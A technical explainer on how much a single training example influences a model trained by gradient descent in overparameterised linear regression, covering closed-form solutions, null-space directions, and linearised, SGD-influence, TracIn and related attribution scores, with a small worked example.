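# Cumulative influence of a single training example under gradient descent in overparameterised linear regression, and its long-run limit

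## What are the model, the training procedure and the solution it reaches?

Training data attribution measures how much a single training example contributes to what a trained model does. People who build models use it largely to pick data. Someone who wants to fine-tune a language model (train a general-purpose model further on a smaller, specialised dataset) often has a large pool of examples of mixed origin and only a small sample of the task the model will face. They need to find the examples in the pool that are worth training on.

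The most direct test of whether a training example helps is to train a model on a base collection of examples, train it again from the same starting point with the extra example added, and compare the two models' losses on a validation set, a separate group of examples used in neither run. If the second model has the lower loss, the extra example helped.

The test is simple but requires far too much computation. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari, 2026) used a pool of 36,864 examples, of which 4,096 formed the base set. Testing the rest one at a time would have taken 32,768 additional training runs, and in the larger experiments each run would have trained a language model with eight billion parameters. Practical methods therefore replace the second run with an approximation, which raises the question of what the approximation measures, especially when training is long.

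Linear regression with more features than training examples is about the simplest setting in which that question has an exact answer. As in large neural networks, training can fit every example perfectly, and many different parameter settings do so. Jain and colleagues defend it as a model of fine-tuning, arguing that fine-tuning changes a network's weights only a little, so the network behaves roughly like a linear function of them.

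### Two runs and one score

Each input x has a feature vector ψ(x), a list of p numbers. The model has a parameter vector θ, also of length p, and its prediction is the inner product ψ(x)ᵀθ: multiply each feature by its parameter and add up. The residual is the target minus the prediction, and the loss on an example is half the squared residual. (The half is there to cancel a factor of two in the derivative.)

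The base set contains m examples. Their feature vectors are the rows of an m × p matrix Ψ, and their targets are the entries of a vector y. Fitting the base set exactly means solving Ψθ = y, which is m equations in p unknowns. The model is overparameterised when p is greater than m, and in that case, if the system has a solution, it has infinitely many.

Training is full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole base set:

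θ ← θ + η Ψᵀ(y − Ψθ)

Here η is the step size. The vector y − Ψθ holds the current residuals, and multiplying it by Ψᵀ sums the base feature vectors, each weighted by its example's residual. An example therefore moves θ in the direction of its feature vector if the model under-predicts it, and in the opposite direction if the model over-predicts it. Training involves no random sampling, so two runs from the same start can differ only because one includes an example that the other lacks.

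Jain and colleagues write the base run as a step of size ηm on the mean loss, and the run with the extra example as a step of size η(m + 1) on its own mean loss. These factors cancel the averaging, which leaves the update above, with one more term when the extra example is present. At any given θ, each of the other examples therefore contributes the same amount to the update in both runs. If both runs had used the same step size on the mean loss, adding an example would also have multiplied every other example's contribution by m/(m + 1), and the comparison would have mixed this change with the effect of the extra example itself.

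Call an example outside the base set, whose influence is in question, a candidate. Write R_val(θ) for the validation loss, the mean of half the squared residuals over the validation set. Let θ_s be the parameters after s steps on the base set alone, and θ_s⁺ the parameters after s steps on the base set plus the candidate. The exact score over L steps is

S = (1/L) Σ [R_val(θ_s) − R_val(θ_s⁺)], summed over s = 1, …, L.

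A positive score means that the candidate is helpful. The score is an average over the whole course of training, so it depends on L as well as on the data, and it needs two real runs. The linearised score, a first-order approximation to it, needs only the run on the base set. (A sister question, leave-one-out, starts from an example already in the base set and takes it away.)

### A base set of two examples

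An example small enough to check by hand will illustrate what follows. It has three features and two base examples. The first base example has features (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the second has features (1, 1, 0) and target 3. The step size is η = 0.2 and training starts at θ = (0, 0, 0). The validation set is a single point with features (1, 1, 1) and target 4.

The third feature is zero in both base examples, so the base set carries no information about the third parameter, but that feature is nonzero at the validation point.

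At the start every prediction is zero and the residuals equal the targets, 1 and 3. The first step adds 0.2 × 1 × (1, 0, 0) and 0.2 × 3 × (1, 1, 0), which gives θ = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The run continues like this:

| Step | Parameters | Base residuals | Validation residual | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1, 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.2, 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.38 |
| 2 | (1.16, 0.92, 0) | −0.16, 0.92 | 1.92 | 1.843 |
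| 10 | (1.278, 1.548, 0) | −0.278, 0.174 | 1.174 | 0.689 |
| 50 | (1.012, 1.981, 0) | −0.012, 0.007 | 1.007 | 0.507 |
| limit | (1, 2, 0) | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The closed form explains why the model ends up fitting both base examples exactly, why the validation residual settles at 1, and why the third parameter never changes. It also explains why the first example's residual passes through zero almost at once, goes negative, and then slowly returns towards zero over dozens of steps.

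### Gradient descent in closed form

We track the vector of base residuals, e = y − Ψθ, instead of the parameters θ. One step changes θ by ηΨᵀe, so it changes the predictions on the base set by ηΨΨᵀe. The matrix G = ΨΨᵀ is the m × m Gram matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the feature vectors of base examples i and j. This entry is the amount by which example j's contribution to the step shifts the prediction on example i, per unit of step size and of example j's residual.

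Since the predictions rise by ηGe, the residuals fall by the same amount, and one step turns e into (I − ηG)e. From a zero start the first residual vector is y. After k steps it is

e_k = (I − ηG)^k y.

The parameters are the sum of all the updates so far, each of them ηΨᵀ times the residuals at that moment:

θ_k = ηΨᵀ [I + (I − ηG) + (I − ηG)² + … + (I − ηG)^(k−1)] y.

The bracket is a geometric series in a matrix. Multiply it by ηG, which is I minus the common ratio, and all the terms cancel except the first and the last, leaving I − (I − ηG)^k. If G has an inverse, then

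θ_k = ΨᵀG⁻¹ (I − (I − ηG)^k) y.

This formula is exact at every step. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, prove an equivalent formula by induction, written with the p × p matrix ΨᵀΨ, and give the identity that converts it to the Gram form. The Gram form is more convenient when p is very large, because the matrix to invert has only as many rows and columns as there are base examples.

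G has an inverse exactly when the base feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Xu and colleagues assume this, which is a mild assumption when p is much larger than m. It fails, for example, when the same input occurs twice. If the two copies have the same target, an exact fit may still exist, and the pseudoinverse of Ψ (a generalised inverse that ignores the redundant directions) replaces ΨᵀG⁻¹. If their targets differ, no parameter vector fits both, so the residuals cannot all reach zero.

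For the two base examples above,

G = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] and G⁻¹ = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]].

### When training converges, and how fast

The power (I − ηG)^k determines how gradient descent converges, and it can be analysed one eigenvector of G at a time. An eigenvector of G is a direction in the space of residuals that G only scales, by a factor equal to its eigenvalue. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the residual's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue γ by 1 − ηγ, independently of the components along the other eigenvectors.

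Grosse, in *A Toy Model*, a set of lecture notes on the dynamics of neural network training, goes through the cases. If ηγ lies between 0 and 1, the component shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2 it changes sign at every step and still shrinks. At exactly 2 it flips back and forth for ever, and beyond 2 it grows without bound. Convergence in every direction therefore requires

0 < η < 2 / (largest eigenvalue of G).

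*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie et al., 2019) uses the same update and requires a step size of at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because it rules out step sizes at which the residuals change sign but still converge. Grosse's version looks different because his loss is a mean over the training set, so his step size corresponds to ηm.

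The published theorem of Jain and colleagues inverts the fraction in its step-size condition. It requires η to be less than half the largest eigenvalue of G (written as ‖Ψ‖²/2, with the operator norm), but the correct bound is 2 divided by that eigenvalue. In the small example, the eigenvalues are about 2.618 and 0.382, so the true limit on the step size is about 0.764, whereas the printed condition allows anything up to about 1.309. With η = 1, the base residuals go from (1, 3) to (−3, −4), then (4, 7), then (−7, −11), and training diverges. The error does not affect the theorem itself, since the proof only uses the shrinking factors being below 1 in size.

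With η = 0.2 the two factors are 0.476 and 0.924, so the fast component halves in slightly less than one step and the slow one in almost nine. The fast direction is roughly (0.53, 0.85) in the space of residuals, an error of the same sign on both base examples. Since both examples share the first feature, an update from either one reduces this error. The slow direction is roughly (0.85, −0.53), where the prediction is too high on one example and too low on the other, and the two updates partly cancel. The first residual follows its odd path because the same-sign error disappears in a few steps, while the opposite-sign error takes dozens. Each component shrinks steadily, but a residual is the sum of two components that shrink at different speeds, so it need not shrink steadily.

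On realistic data the gap in speeds can be much wider. In the random-feature setting of Xu and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix grows in proportion to the number of training examples, while the smallest stays of constant order. The largest eigenvalue limits the stable step size and the smallest determines how long training takes to converge, so gradient descent may need very many steps to get close to its long-run limit.

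### The interpolating solution

With a stable step size, (I − ηG)^k tends to zero and the parameters tend to

θ̂ = ΨᵀG⁻¹y.

This is the interpolating solution, which fits the base set exactly because Ψθ̂ = GG⁻¹y = y. In the example, G⁻¹y = (−1, 2), so θ̂ = −1·(1, 0, 0) + 2·(1, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 0), the last row of the table.

The entries of G⁻¹y are the coefficients with which the base feature vectors combine into θ̂. When training starts from zero, each coefficient equals η times the sum of that example's residuals over the entire run. The first base example has coefficient −1 because its residuals sum to −5. The model briefly under-predicted it at first, then over-predicted it for so long that the early residuals contributed little to the sum. The second example's residuals sum to 10.

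There are other exact fits. Any vector (1, 2, c) predicts 1 and 3 on the base examples, whatever the value of c. Gradient descent from zero arrives at c = 0 because every update is a combination of base feature vectors, and so the parameters can never leave the space that those vectors span. The same argument works for any Ψ, and it also shows what is special about the limit. Suppose θ̂ + z is another exact fit. Then Ψz = 0, so z is orthogonal to every base feature vector and hence to θ̂, which is a combination of them. By Pythagoras,

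‖θ̂ + z‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖z‖²,

and θ̂ is the exact fit with the smallest norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives this proof for the continuous-time version of gradient descent. In the example the squared norm is 5 at θ̂ and 5 + c² at any other exact fit.

For this step, Jain and colleagues rely on *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021), which uses optimality conditions. A vector is the smallest-norm interpolator if it fits the data exactly and lies in the span of the rows of Ψ, so any procedure that stays in that span and ends at an exact fit reaches the same solution. The step size doesn't affect this solution, as long as training converges.

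Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength λ on ‖θ‖² to the training loss, and its solution is Ψᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹y. As λ goes to zero, this tends to the solution that gradient descent reaches when started from zero. In the small example, the ridge solution is about (1.069, 1.756, 0) for λ = 0.1 and tends to (1, 2, 0). Gradient descent reaches this limit without a penalty in its loss, an effect usually called implicit regularisation.

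The effect can depend on both the parameterisation and the optimiser. Zhao studies a variant in which each parameter is the square of another quantity and gradient descent runs on that quantity. From a very small start, and under regularity conditions, the limit is then a non-negative solution with the smallest sum of entries, which is generally a different vector. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (2026) proves that a family of optimisers including normalised gradient descent and gradient clipping still converges to the exact fit nearest the starting point. For preconditioners that treat directions unequally, the same paper gives an example in which the end point depends on the step size, and it reports numerical evidence of the same for a simplified version of Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks. Applying the formula for θ̂ to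 an Adam-trained model therefore needs a further argument, even if the model is linear.

θ̂ is not necessarily a good model either. Xu and colleagues simulated regressions with 100 examples and 1,000 features. When the variance of the i-th feature fell off as 1/i², the excess risk (expected loss above that of the best linear predictor) was about 0.21 at the best step of training and about 43 at the smallest-norm interpolator, where training ends. Part of the noise in the targets lies along the slow directions, and the later steps fit it. An influence score averaged over a short run can therefore describe models that are quite different from θ̂ and possibly much better.

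### Starting somewhere other than zero

Fine-tuning does not start from zero. From a general starting point θ_0, the first residual vector is y − Ψθ_0 in place of y, and nothing else in the derivation changes:

θ_k = θ_0 + ΨᵀG⁻¹ (I − (I − ηG)^k)(y − Ψθ_0).

The limit is θ_0 + ΨᵀG⁻¹(y − Ψθ_0), which Bartlett et al. and Grosse both identify as the exact fit closest to the starting point. The step-size condition and convergence speeds are the same as before.

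If training starts at a nonzero θ_0, we can measure the parameters as a displacement from θ_0 and replace each target with its residual under the initial model. The problem is then again a regression that starts at zero. Linear models of pretrained networks are usually set up this way, with θ as the change in the weights and the targets as corrections to the pretrained predictions. Assuming a zero start therefore loses no generality, provided that we apply the same shift to the candidates and the validation points.

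The starting point can still greatly affect validation loss. In the small example, training from (0, 0, 1) ends at (1, 2, 1), where the validation loss is 0. Training from (0, 0, −1) ends at (1, 2, −1), where the validation residual is 2 and the loss is 2. All these models fit the base set perfectly, so they have the same training loss.

### The directions that the base set leaves free

The third parameter in the example is a direction in which the base set exerts no pull. A general formula for such directions comes from splitting an arbitrary vector v into a part that the base feature vectors can build and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. Write the first part as Ψᵀc, with unknown coefficients c. The remainder is orthogonal to every base feature vector when Ψ(v − Ψᵀc) = 0, that is, when Gc = Ψv. Hence c = G⁻¹Ψv, and the remainder is Pv with

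P = I − ΨᵀG⁻¹Ψ.

This matrix, P, is the null-space projector. The null space of Ψ is the set of vectors z with Ψz = 0, which are the changes to θ that leave every base prediction unchanged. P is symmetric, P² = P, and ΨP = 0. The squared length of Pv is vᵀPv, which is the squared distance from v to the span of the base feature vectors. In the example, ΨᵀG⁻¹Ψ has ones in the first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so P keeps the third coordinate of a vector and sets the other two to zero.

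P makes the limit from a general start easy to write: it is θ̂ + Pθ_0. Training overwrites the part of the starting point that the base set can reach and preserves the rest for ever. One can see the preservation in a single step. A displacement z from the current parameters becomes (I − ηΨᵀΨ)z after one update, and if z lies in the null space of Ψ this is just z again, with no decay. (The appendix of Jain and colleagues describes P as the projector onto the null space of I − ηΨᵀΨ, which is another slip: the relevant null space is that of Ψ.)

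If the targets come from some true parameter vector β plus mean-zero noise, Hastie and colleagues show that the interpolating solution θ̂ equals β − Pβ on average. The solution therefore misses Pβ, where P is the same matrix as before, because the base set contains no information about that part of β. The missing part tends to grow as the number of features increases with the number of examples fixed, because the base feature vectors then span a smaller share of the space.

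### Four candidates

The table lists the candidates to score in the small example, where r(i) is the residual of candidate i. All residuals in the table are at the interpolating solution θ̂ = (1, 2, 0), which has a validation residual of 1 and a validation loss of 0.5.

| Candidate | Features | Target | Prediction at θ̂ | Residual r(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
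| C | (0, 1, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The model predicts 2 for all four candidates, because they share the same first two features and the third entry of θ̂ is zero. The parameter vector (1, 2, 1) fits both base examples, the validation point, and candidates A and B exactly, so we can treat it as the true vector and A and B as clean data. Candidate C has the same features as A, but its target is 2 too high. Candidate D's target is 3 too high.

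C and D have equal residuals at θ̂ for different reasons. D's features are those of the second base example minus those of the first, so every exact fit to the base set predicts 3 − 1 = 2 on D. Since D's target is 5, no parameter vector fits both D and the base set exactly. By contrast, C's features include the third coordinate, and the parameter vector (1, 2, 3) fits C and both base examples exactly. However, that vector predicts 6 on the validation point, where the target is 4.

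Both runs must be stable, and the run with a candidate has the tighter limit on its step size. This is because adding an example can only raise the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, by at most the squared length of the new feature vector. B has the longest feature vector of the four, and with B the largest eigenvalue is at most 2.618 + 5 = 7.618, so any step size below 0.262 is safe. At η = 0.2, the run with D settles at a compromise between targets that no parameter vector can fit together, and all the other runs converge.

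After a single step from zero, the base run has a validation loss of 3.38. Adding A to that step lowers the loss by 2.40, B by 3.36, C by 3.20 and D by 2.10. All four look helpful, and C, with its inflated target, looks better than its clean counterpart A. At the start every prediction is zero and the validation target is 4, so any example that raises the validation prediction lowers the loss, whether or not its own target is right.

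## How is one example's effect carried through later training steps?

When a candidate joins the base set, the first training step moves the parameters further than the base run does. At each later step, the base examples undo some of that extra movement. The candidate also pushes the parameters again at each step, with a new residual, so after t steps the difference between the two runs combines t pushes made at different steps. The exact score S compares the validation losses of the two runs at every step, so it depends on all these pushes together. A formula with a separate term for each push shows which ones last.

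### Giving the candidate a weight

Let candidate i, with feature vector ψ_i and target y_i, enter every update with a weight ε:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ηΨᵀ(y − Ψθ_t) + εη(y_i − ψ_iᵀθ_t)ψ_i.

Setting ε = 0 gives the base run, and ε = 1 gives the run with the candidate. Write Δ_t for the derivative of θ_t with respect to ε at ε = 0. Both runs start at the same point, so Δ_0 = 0, and differentiating the update gives

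Δ_{t+1} = HΔ_t + η r_t(i) ψ_i, with H = I − ηΨᵀΨ.

Here r_t(i) is the candidate's residual at step t of the base run. The last term is the new push, and H is what one step of training on the base set does to a displacement that is already there. The matrix ΨᵀΨ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature) of the summed base loss. Jain and colleagues derive the recursion for general losses, where the Hessian changes as the parameters move. In the linear model it is the same everywhere, so H is constant. (Much of the literature uses the letter H for the Hessian itself.)

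Differentiation also produces the term −εηψ_iψ_iᵀΔ_t, which vanishes at ε = 0. This term represents the candidate's own curvature. As the model moves towards the candidate's target, the candidate's residual shrinks, so its next contribution to the update is smaller. The recursion omits this effect because it takes every residual from a run trained without the candidate.

The omission first matters at the second step. Candidate A starts with a residual of 3, so its first push is 0.2 × 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (0, 0.6, 0.6). One step later, its residual is 2.4 in the base run but 1.2 in the run that includes A. The recursion uses 2.4, so its second push is twice the size of the real one.

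### The linearised score as a double sum

Applying the recursion t times gives

Δ_t = η Σ r_s(i) H^(t−1−s) ψ_i, summed over s = 0, …, t − 1.

To get a score from this displacement, we multiply it by the slope of the validation loss. Let the rows of Ψ_val be the feature vectors of the m_val validation points, and let r_val,t be their residuals at step t of the base run. To first order, the candidate lowers the validation loss at step t by ⟨r_val,t, Ψ_valΔ_t⟩/m_val. The average over L steps is the linearised score:

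S_lin = (η / (L m_val)) Σ r_s(i) ⟨r_val,t, Ψ_val H^(t−1−s) ψ_i⟩, summed over 0 ≤ s < t ≤ L.

A push enters at step s, and we measure the validation loss at step t. Earlier pushes appear in more terms of the sum, from L terms for a push at step 0 down to one term for a push at step L − 1.

For a single step the sum has one term. In the small example it is 3.12 for A, 6.24 for B, 5.20 for C and 2.60 for D, against true reductions of 2.40, 3.36, 3.20 and 2.10. The estimates rank the examples correctly but are too large. The candidate's own curvature does not affect the first step, so the whole gap comes from replacing the quadratic validation loss with its slope. For A, the validation prediction rises by 1.2, and the missing term is half of 1.2 squared, or 0.72. Over two steps, omitting the candidate's curvature also matters, and S_lin is 3.40 for A while S is 2.06.

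The example uses large steps and only two base examples, so a poor approximation is expected. Jain and colleagues prove that the error can be much smaller. Under smoothness conditions and with a step size of order 1/m, they bound |S − S_lin| by a constant over m², while S_lin is typically of order 1/m. However, they also assume that the base loss curves upwards in every direction. In an overparameterised linear model, the loss is flat in at least p − m directions, so their bound doesn't apply.

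### How the base set acts on a push

We can split the candidate's feature vector with the null-space projector P. Since HP = P and HΨᵀ = Ψᵀ(I − ηG), k further steps of training turn ψ_i into

H^k ψ_i = Pψ_i + Ψᵀ(I − ηG)^k G⁻¹Ψψ_i.

The first term does not depend on k, because training does not change components in the null space. The second term decays at the same rates as the base residuals, with the component for each eigenvalue γ of G multiplied by 1 − ηγ at every step. A displacement along the base features changes the base predictions, so gradient descent removes it like any other training error.

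The table tracks only the first pushes from A and D. The validation prediction columns show how much each push still raises that prediction.

| Further steps | A's first push | Effect on validation prediction | D's first push | Effect on validation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (−0.12, 0.48, 0.6) | 0.96 | (−0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 |
| 10 | (−0.121, 0.196, 0.6) | 0.675 | (−0.202, 0.327, 0) | 0.125 |
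| 50 | (−0.005, 0.008, 0.6) | 0.603 | (−0.008, 0.014, 0) | 0.005 |

Half of A's push lies along the free third feature, and that half is unchanged after 50 steps. D's push has no component along that feature and almost disappears. During those steps, both pushes gain a negative first coordinate, although neither candidate uses the first feature. This happens because either push makes the prediction for the second base example too high, and correcting it lowers both parameters that example uses, including the first.

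D still has an effect late in training because new pushes replace the old ones as they fade. Once D's residual has settled at 3, the new pushes balance the fading, and Δ_t levels off at (−3, 6, 0). The third coordinate of A's displacement, however, keeps growing by about 0.2 per step, which makes S_lin grow in proportion to training time.

### SGD-influence and its successors

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara introduced this calculation to data attribution in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019). To find harmful training examples, they compared an ordinary run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a random batch of examples at each step) with a run that skips one example, and called the difference in parameters the SGD-influence. Their estimate multiplies the skipped example's gradient by I − ηH once for every later batch, where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size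 and H is the Hessian for that batch.

Hara and colleagues store the parameters at every training step, then work backwards from the last step, multiplying the validation gradient by each step's factor. One backward pass scores every training example, whereas a direct calculation would carry a separate displacement forward for each one.

In the linear model, SGD-influence keeps everything that the recursion for Δ_t keeps. If training uses the example only once, the estimated displacement is exact, because both runs use the same batches from then on and the gradients are linear in θ. If training uses it again, the example's own curvature makes the estimate approximate. Hara and colleagues bound the error uniformly for losses that curve in every direction. For other losses, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, which makes it weak for long runs.

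The main obstacle was the amount of computation required. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the largest model they knew of on which anyone had carried out the exact calculation had 300,000 parameters. Much of the later work is on finding parts of the calculation to leave out.

In *HYDRA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) omit the Hessian and prove that the resulting error is bounded under moderate conditions. In the linear model, this replaces H with the identity, so the example's push at each step keeps its full size through later steps. This is correct for A's third coordinate, but for D the approximate displacement grows by 0.6 per step throughout training, while the true recursion levels off.

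SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, keeps the decay but summarises it. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average Hessian and the example's average gradient as constant within each. The pushes in a segment of K steps then form a geometric series. In a direction with curvature σ, their sum is approximately the gradient times

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ.

When the curvature σ is high, this factor is about 1/σ, because earlier updates decay as fast as new ones arrive. As the curvature goes to zero, the factor approaches ηK, because the updates don't decay. D and the third coordinate of A show these two behaviours. A second factor, exp(−ηKσ), gives the fraction of the displacement from earlier segments that remains after the current one.

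SOURCE loses little accuracy in the linear model, where the Hessian really is constant. It replaces the changing residual r_s(i) with its average over the segment, and the power (1 − ηγ)^K with an exponential. Over ten steps of the small example, the exponential gives a slow factor of 0.466 instead of 0.452. Neural networks are harder because the Hessian must also be approximated. Even so, in tests on models with up to 120 million parameters, Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE generally predicted the results of retraining on random subsets better than competing methods, including TracIn and classical influence functions. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or had been trained on two datasets in turn.

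Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) improved the Hessian calculation that SOURCE and classical influence functions share, in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. They also found in tests that low-curvature directions are essential for good influence estimates. The linear model gives a reason to expect this, since an example's effect lasts longest in those directions.

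*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) uses a related shortcut. It fixes both the Hessian and the example's gradient at their values in the trained model, then sums the same series. For a candidate in the linear model, this means using the final residual r(i) at every step. The result leaves out the larger updates early in training, but it grows at the right rate in the null space.

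### Scoring each step separately

An example may have more influence at one point in training than at another. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates the effect of removing an example from a single step. For each example and step, it computes a data value embedding, which is the example's push at that step carried forward to the end of training. The embedding's inner product with the gradient at a test point estimates the effect on that point's loss. In the linear model, the embedding for step s equals the corresponding term of Δ_t up to sign, so the embeddings sum to the whole displacement.

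To reduce the computation this takes, Wang, Song and colleagues approximate the Hessian by summing the outer products of the training gradients (each gradient times its own transpose). This approximation is widely used for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, but it works badly with squared loss. The gradient of a base example is its residual times its feature vector, up to sign, so the approximation weights each example's curvature by its squared residual instead of the correct weight of 1. By step 10 of the small example, those weights are about 0.08 and 0.03. As the residuals vanish, so does the estimated curvature, and the method treats late pushes as permanent, even those that training on the base set would remove.

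In Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, Wang, Song and colleagues found that the influence of data was high very early in training, then low for a long time, and rose towards the end. The linear model may partly explain this pattern. Early pushes tend to be large because the residuals are large, and late pushes have had little time to decay. For the part of a push in the null space, only the size of the residual matters, not the timing or the decay.

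More recent work computes the derivative without approximating the Hessian. *MAGIC* (2025) obtains the exact influence function of a training run by differentiating through the entire run, which needs a separate backward replay of training for each prediction. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of replays. Because differentiation is linear, one replay can compute the influences on a weighted combination of many predictions, and a few well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the influences on all of them.

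"Exact" here describes the derivative, which in the linear model is Δ_t itself. The method does not necessarily give the result of a second run, because a derivative at ε = 0 omits the candidate's own curvature. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues report that MAGIC predicts the effects of removing data almost perfectly, so the omission evidently had little effect on accuracy in the settings tested. That may not hold everywhere, since *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies MAGIC while a model is acquiring a capability, finds that the validity of the attributions depends on the training recipe.

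### TracIn and the unpropagated score

The option that takes the least computation is to ignore the later steps. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines an example's idealised influence as the total fall in the loss on a test point over the steps that use that example. If every step uses one example, the influences of all the examples add up to the total fall in the test loss over training. The paper's method, TracIn, approximates the fall at each step by the step size times the inner product of the training and test gradients. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, these approximations, summed over the examples in each step, had a correlation of 0.978 with the real changes in loss. In practice, TracIn uses only a few saved checkpoints.

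Pruthi and colleagues allow scores for examples outside the training set, with the caution that such examples had no effect on the checkpoints. We can therefore apply the formula to a candidate. Averaged over the steps of the base run, it gives the unpropagated score:

(η / (L m_val)) Σ r_s(i) ⟨r_val,s, Ψ_val ψ_i⟩, summed over s = 1, …, L.

The double sum is now a single sum, and H no longer appears. Apart from a one-step shift in when the residuals are evaluated, the remaining terms are those of S_lin with t = s + 1. Each push is credited only for the validation loss immediately afterwards, as if it vanished after one step. HYDRA makes the opposite error and treats every push as permanent.

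The long-run value is easy to find. As the base run converges, r_s(i) tends to r(i) and r_val,s tends to r_val, the residuals at the interpolating solution. The terms of the sum therefore converge, and their average has the same limit:

(η / m_val) r(i) ⟨r_val, Ψ_val ψ_i⟩.

The candidate's features enter through their plain inner products with the validation features. This is the ordinary kernel, ψ(x)ᵀψ(x′), and it counts every shared feature in full, including those that the base set already determines. In the small example the validation residual is 1, and the inner products with the validation point are 2 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Multiplying by the step size and the candidates' residuals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 gives

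- A: 0.4
- B: 1.2
- C: 1.2
- D: 0.6

The average approaches these limits slowly because the large early terms stay in it. For A, it is still 0.60 after 50 steps and 0.41 after 1,000.

In the long run, the unpropagated score ranks D above A, while the linearised score ranks A above D for every length of run. The unpropagated score ranks D higher because D has a large residual and shares the second feature with the validation point. It does not account for how training on the base set keeps undoing D's updates to the weight on that feature.

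Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the purpose. Pruthi and colleagues avoid measuring influence by removal because, if a training set contains two copies of an important example, deleting one is likely to change nothing, although the copies together matter. Crediting each example with the progress made when training uses it does not have that problem. But someone choosing data to add wants to know what the addition will change, which depends on whether the base set already determines the prediction.

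There is also a middle course. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, carry each push forward by K steps and then take its inner product with the current validation gradient. At K = 0 nothing is carried forward, while the largest possible K follows the push to the end of training. For the linear model at the interpolating solution, we only have to replace ψ_i with H^Kψ_i in the limit above:

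| Candidate | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.225 | 0.201 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.850 | 0.802 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.675 | 0.603 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

B and C are no longer tied after one step of look-ahead, and D has fallen below A by ten steps. B loses the smallest proportion of its effect on the validation point, because most of that effect comes through the free third feature.

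In the linear model there is no reason to stop at a small K, since H carries a single push forward without error. For neural networks, however, Deng and colleagues found that the error of the first-order approximation grows with the learning rate and the number of steps a push is carried forward. When they selected data during training, a small or moderate K worked at least as well as following the push to the end. In a test on MNIST, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001.

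An example's later effect also depends on the optimiser. Most modern models are trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update using a running record of past gradients. An example's gradient changes that record as well as the parameters, so it also affects how later updates are scaled. On GPT-2, a small language model, estimates of examples' effects that assumed plain SGD had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the true effects at a learning rate of 0.0001. When Deng and colleagues traced the effects through AdamW's update rule instead, the correlation rose to 0.73.

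## What does the linearised influence, averaged over time, converge to?

In the small example, every step adds about 0.2 to the third coordinate of candidate A's displacement, and training on the base set never takes any of it away. The linearised score of such a candidate has no finite limit. Its growth rate does have one, and Theorem 3 of Jain and colleagues gives a formula for it. With three corrections, explained below, the theorem reads

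S_lin(L) / L → (η / (2 m_val)) r(i) ⟨r_val, Ψ_val P ψ_i⟩ as L → ∞.

Training starts from zero and uses a constant step size η between 0 and 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix G. The residuals r(i) and r_val are those of the interpolating solution θ̂, and P is the null-space projector. (The theorem gives the same limit for a score that comes from training on the validation data.)

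In the example, η/2 is 0.1, the validation residual is 1, and P keeps only the third feature. The validation point has a 1 there, so the inner product is just the candidate's third feature:

- A: 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1
- B: 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4
- C: 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3
- D: 0.1 × 3 × 0 = 0

### Dividing by L twice

S_lin is already an average over the L steps of training, and the theorem divides it by L again. The limit is therefore half the rate at which the effect grows, not a long-run average effect.

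The half comes from averaging an effect that grows steadily from about zero. The effect at step t is ⟨r_val,t, Ψ_valΔ_t⟩/m_val, and once the early transients have died away, it grows by the same amount at every step, which is 0.2 for A. After L steps, A's effect is therefore roughly 0.2L, and its average, S_lin, is about half that, or roughly 0.1L.

| Candidate | S_lin after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | S_lin / L after 1,000 | Limit of S_lin / L |
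|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.52 | 14.13 | 104.10 | 0.104 | 0.1 |
| B | 11.17 | 48.54 | 408.41 | 0.408 | 0.4 |
| C | 8.75 | 36.48 | 306.32 | 0.306 | 0.3 |
| D | 2.78 | 3.02 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0 |

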